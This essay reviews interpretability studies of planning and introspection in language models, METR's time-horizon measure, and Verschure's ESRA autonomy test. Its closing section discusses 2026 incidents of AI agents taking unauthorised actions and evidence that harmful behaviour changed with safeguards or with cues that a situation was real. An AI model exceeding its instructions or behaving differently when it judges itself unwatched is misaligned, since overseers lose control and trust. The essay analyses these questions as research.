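A poet can choose a line's rhyme first and write towards it, or start writing and find a rhyme when she gets to the end. The finished poem may not show which she did. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, writes rhymes. Anthropic, the model's developer, published an example in which the first line is about someone who saw a carrot and had to "grab it", and the model's second line is "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

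Before the model wrote the line ending "like a starving rabbit", its activations at the preceding line break contained a pattern that stood for "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed this pattern, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. When they inserted a pattern for "green", it produced "green", which doesn't rhyme. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, from "like a starving" to "a powerful", to suit the new ending, so the ending seems to have shaped the words before it.

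In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one model that outsiders cannot inspect. They tested 23 models that anyone can download, with 1 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For each of ten rhyme sounds, they averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines. They then used the difference between two averages to push the model from one sound towards another, such as from "-ing" towards "-ight". After a push at a single position, most models rhymed with the new sound about as often as they normally rhymed with the old one.

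Maar and colleagues also deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked each model to finish what was left. Every model supplied the original rhyme sound more often than chance. The researchers conclude that such planning is universal, even in models with a billion parameters.

This conclusion seems too strong. Pushing the activations worked most consistently at the last word of the first line, where it is much like changing the word itself. A model that computed the rhyme only at the end of the second line would respond the same way. The deletion test is better evidence, but a couplet about darkness may end in "night" even if the model had not planned it.

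Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested the line break separately in 14 open models. They copied activations from a run in which the first line ended in "fear" into a run in which it ended in "fright", then checked whether the second line rhymed with "fear". In 13 of the models, copying at the line break had almost no effect, and the rhyme still depended on the last word of the first line. This was true even though a simple decoder could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in several of those models.

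Gemma-3-27B was the exception. Copying at the line break redirected its rhyme 63% of the time at the most effective layer (95% interval 48% to 78%). Most of the effect passed through five of the model's attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. This result is based on five pairs of prompts. Ma and Rui add that the model may respond to a rhyme inserted at the line break without normally using the one already there.

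In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model plans only if it has a representation of a later word that causes it both to write that word and to prepare for it. Predictable output is not enough, since a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 is predictable but plans nothing. Their simplest example involves planning one word ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" before it gets to "accountant".

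The largest Qwen-3 model traced, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it. The smallest models always chose "a". Removing the "accountant" pattern made "an" less likely, and making the pattern five times stronger helped models that had chosen wrongly. This is good evidence of planning, though only over a very short distance.

The couplets gave a different result. Hanna and Ameisen could get the larger models to switch to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The models seemed to start the line with little planning and retrieve the rhyme sound near the end.

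The studies show that some language models plan, and that many rhyme without planning a whole line. They do not establish the limits of planning in the leading models of 2026, which are much more capable than the ones tested. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning, because it supplies the correct next word even after a bad start. Models that learn by trial and error on their own output have to continue from their mistakes, so their training may encourage planning more. In the models of evolution, similarly, planning was worthwhile only where poor planning did harm.

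### World models that affect action

The theorem of Richens and colleagues implies that an agent good enough at long tasks must have information about how its world works. Experiments are needed to show whether a particular system uses that information. In an early test in 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could still read the positions of the pieces from its activations. When they changed the activations to flip the colour of one piece, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. Ma and Rui cite later work confirming that this board information affects the network's predictions, along with evidence that a chess network looks ahead.

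The Othello network predicts moves without trying to win, but the agent studied in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) pursues a goal. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can easily get one stuck against a wall. The agent learned from rewards alone, without being given a model of the game. The researchers found that its activations represented where it would walk and which way it would push each box. When they wrote a different route into the activations, a kind of intervention missing from the rat experiments, the agent tended to follow the new route.

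A system could still do well using rules of thumb that only look like a world model. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of simulated planets. It predicted the orbits accurately, but when they adapted it to predict the forces on the planets, it did not apply Newton's laws. It behaved as if it had learned shortcuts that worked only for the original task.

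The Sokoban agent might also rely on shortcuts about boxes and walls. Its plans would still guide its actions, since changing the plans changed what it did, but they might fail in a puzzle with slightly different rules. An animal's knowledge can be just as narrow. The fish that darts into the tentacled snake's mouth is following a rule that works well against most attackers.

### Predicting oneself

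To keep a promise, a person has to foresee when she will be tempted to break it. This kind of self-prediction is useful for control, and it would be more impressive if the agent knew something about itself that an observer could not learn by watching.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could predict its own behaviour better than another model could. They trained one model to answer questions about what it would do in imagined situations, such as what the second letter of its reply would be. They trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour and asked it the same questions. The first model predicted its own behaviour better, even when the second was stronger overall. When further training changed the first model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. Its advantage disappeared on more complex tasks.

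The most obvious alternative explanation for accurate self-prediction is similarity. Someone asked what she would order in a restaurant may just consider what sounds good, which is also how she will later choose. She would predict an identical twin's order equally well. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) tested for this in 21 open models by comparing each model's answers about grammar and likely words with the probabilities it actually assigned. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than those of a closely similar model, so these models showed no special access to their own knowledge of language.

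In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2025) inserted the pattern for a concept into a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In those cases it reported that something was there before naming the concept, so the pattern had not merely pushed the word into its answer. Some models can therefore monitor their internal states, but they do so unreliably and fall well short of what keeping promises requires.

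### How long a task they can carry through

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task a system can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, most of them in software, has the AI system attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t, the curve gives the system's chance of success as

1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

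where k sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The number h is the "50% time horizon", because the chance is one half when t equals h. Suppose that h is 12 hours and k is 1. The system would then succeed at 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour ones. The hours are the person's working time, so a horizon of 12 hours does not mean that the system works for 12 hours.

On this measure, GPT-4 (2023) had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, and GPT-5 (August 2025) had one of about three and a half hours. These figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and a correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026. METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

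The growth is striking, and short tasks like those in the rhyme studies would never have revealed it. Finishing a long task usually requires a system to notice and correct errors, which is control. But a system can also finish longer tasks by making fewer mistakes at each step, without keeping to its goal any better. If it has a 99% chance of getting each step right and cannot recover from an error, it will get through about 69 steps half the time. At 99.9%, it will get through about 690.

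The software around a model may keep repeating the instructions, so the model doesn't have to remember them. To measure persistence, an experimenter could remove the reminders, interrupt the task with a tempting but irrelevant request, and see whether the system returns to its original goal. This experiment could test Verschure's distinction between a longer memory and a commitment.

### The Evaluation Suite for Responsible Autonomy

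Verschure thinks performance can never establish that a system is autonomous, because a system can imitate the outward signs of autonomy. In his companion paper of November 2026, he proposes the Evaluation Suite for Responsible Autonomy (ESRA) to replace Turing's imitation game, in which a machine succeeds if its conversation is mistaken for a person's.

ESRA starts from the null hypothesis that a system has neither autonomy nor responsibility. The tester disturbs one of the six capacities at a time and checks whether the internal change predicted by the theory occurs before the behaviour changes. Fluent performance without that internal change counts as mimicry. Each capacity receives a verdict of supported, refuted or not identified, and a system passes only if all six are supported.

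The test for active decoupling concerns how far an agent trusts its model of the world. In Verschure's design, trust μ moves towards a target that depends on the mismatch ε between the model and what the agent encounters:

new μ = μ + w(target − μ), where target = μ₀ + (1 − μ₀)(1 − ε)

Here μ₀ is the lowest level trust can reach. The rate w is larger when trust is falling than when it is rising, because relying on a bad model can be fatal, while doubting a good one only causes delay. When μ drops below a threshold, simpler reactions replace planning in controlling action.

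Imagine a warehouse robot with μ₀ = 0.2, a threshold of 0.65, and rates of 0.5 for losing trust and 0.1 for regaining it. The tester moves the shelves for two steps and then puts them back:

| Step | Mismatch (ε) | Trust (μ) | What controls the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1.00 | Its planned route |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.70 | Its planned route |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.55 | Simple reactions |
| 3 | 0 | 0.60 | Simple reactions |
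| 4 | 0 | 0.64 | Simple reactions |
| 5 | 0 | 0.67 | Its planned route |

The robot passes only if its trust falls first and its behaviour changes as a result. A sudden threat must also return control to the simple reactions, however high the robot's trust is. If the robot slows down sensibly among the moved shelves but μ stays the same or changes only afterwards, it fails. It also fails if it can't lose trust or can't regain it.

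To test for endogenous drive, the tester manipulates a need. Suppose a robot with a low battery heads for a charger. If the tester recharges the battery remotely, the robot should stop seeking the charger until the battery runs down again. The robot fails the test if it keeps seeking the charger when its battery is full, or if it responds to points offered for visiting the charger as it would to a low battery.

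The agent must also respond to conflict. If the charger stands beside a hot pipe, some needs favour going there, with strength A⁺, and others oppose it, with strength A⁻. The conflict is the smaller of these two strengths. The agent acts only if A⁺ and A⁻ differ by at least a certain bound, which rises with the conflict. With an invented bound of 0.2 plus half the conflict, the robot goes if A⁺ is 0.7 and A⁻ is 0.3, because the difference is 0.4 and the bound is 0.35. If the pipe gets hotter and A⁻ rises to 0.4, the difference falls to 0.3 and the bound rises to 0.4, so the robot holds back and considers other plans. An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock when its battery is low, but it would fail this test if charge were its only need.

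Verschure acknowledges that no AI system has yet gone through the full suite and that nobody has built his own architecture to its full specification. His supplementary material makes a first, partial attempt to apply the suite to recent incidents. It relies on behaviour because the developers of commercial systems do not give outsiders the access needed to change internal variables.

He predicts that a system whose norms come from outside, as guardrails, will conform well in simple tasks but fail on drive, leeway and ownership. He says his theory would be wrong if such a system failed on none of the six capacities, or on all of them.

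One objection is that ESRA measures how closely a system matches Verschure's theory. He answers that it looks for whatever internal variable a system's own architecture specifies, so other designs could pass. This partly answers the objection, but the six capacities still come from him. List could accept every measurement and still deny that a system fails a test of free will by lacking bodily needs or something like them.

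The requirement for internal causes is the best part of the proposal, and it does not depend on the rest. Ma and Rui followed the same principle when they did not count a rhyme they could read from the model's internal state as a plan until they found that changing it changed the poem.

### Two readings of the 2026 incidents

In mid-2026, AI agents took actions that nobody had authorised, which raised wide concern about whether people could control such systems. Verschure blames human failures of design, containment and oversight, and finds no agency in the systems themselves. He cites a finding that one model's harmful behaviour fell more than a hundredfold when it ran inside the ordinary safeguards of a real deployment. Harmful behaviour also became less common when the situation was clearly marked as real. He concludes that the agents were conforming to the setting people had given them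 and had no norms of their own. On his reading, they lacked drive, self-governance and ownership, and the evidence does not identify the other three capacities.

List's explanatory test would suggest another reading, that the agents may have exercised some free will. To explain why an agent went beyond its instructions rather than staying within them, investigators will probably have to mention what it was trying to achieve. If a different goal would have led it to act differently, its goal made the difference. This conclusion depends on how well simpler explanations account for the agents' behavior.

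The effect of the setting is compatible with both readings. People also behave differently in a fire drill than in a real fire, which doesn't suggest that they lack agency and may even show that they understand their situation. But a system could equally have learned to respond to the words that mark a situation as real, without understanding what is at stake. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by varying the wording and the stakes separately.

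Verschure overstates the result when he says that the incidents confirm the null hypothesis, because failing to reject a hypothesis does not confirm it, especially when three of the six capacities could not be identified. His presumption that humans are responsible is easier to defend. List's test gives no reason to abandon it, since even if an agent chose to exceed its instructions, the people who built and deployed it could still deserve all the blame.

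Behaviour alone cannot show which reading is right, because the same action can come from a plan, a habit or an imitation of human text. This is why the interventions on activations matter. But even with complete access to the internal causes, the two philosophers would still disagree about whether a goal that came from a developer can be an agent's own.

AI systems also let researchers run versions of experiments that philosophers could only imagine. Engineers can in principle replay a model's decision exactly, much as Taylor and Dennett's chess programs repeat their games after a restart. The replay would not settle whether a deterministic agent is free, because philosophers on both sides of the free will debate already assume that such an agent would make the same choice every time.

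Manipulation also happens outside thought experiments. Verschure observes that engineers install and shape the "reasons" of artificial systems every day, much as the neuroscientists did with Professor Plum's. An agent with installed norms could pass ESRA, which does not test where the norms came from. Verschure leaves for later work a test of whether a norm depends on the experiences that formed it and whether the agent can revise it through its own mistakes. This test could distinguish a rigid implanted rule from one that the agent has made its own, but Pereboom would still deny that a deterministic agent deserves blame for acting on a rule of its own.
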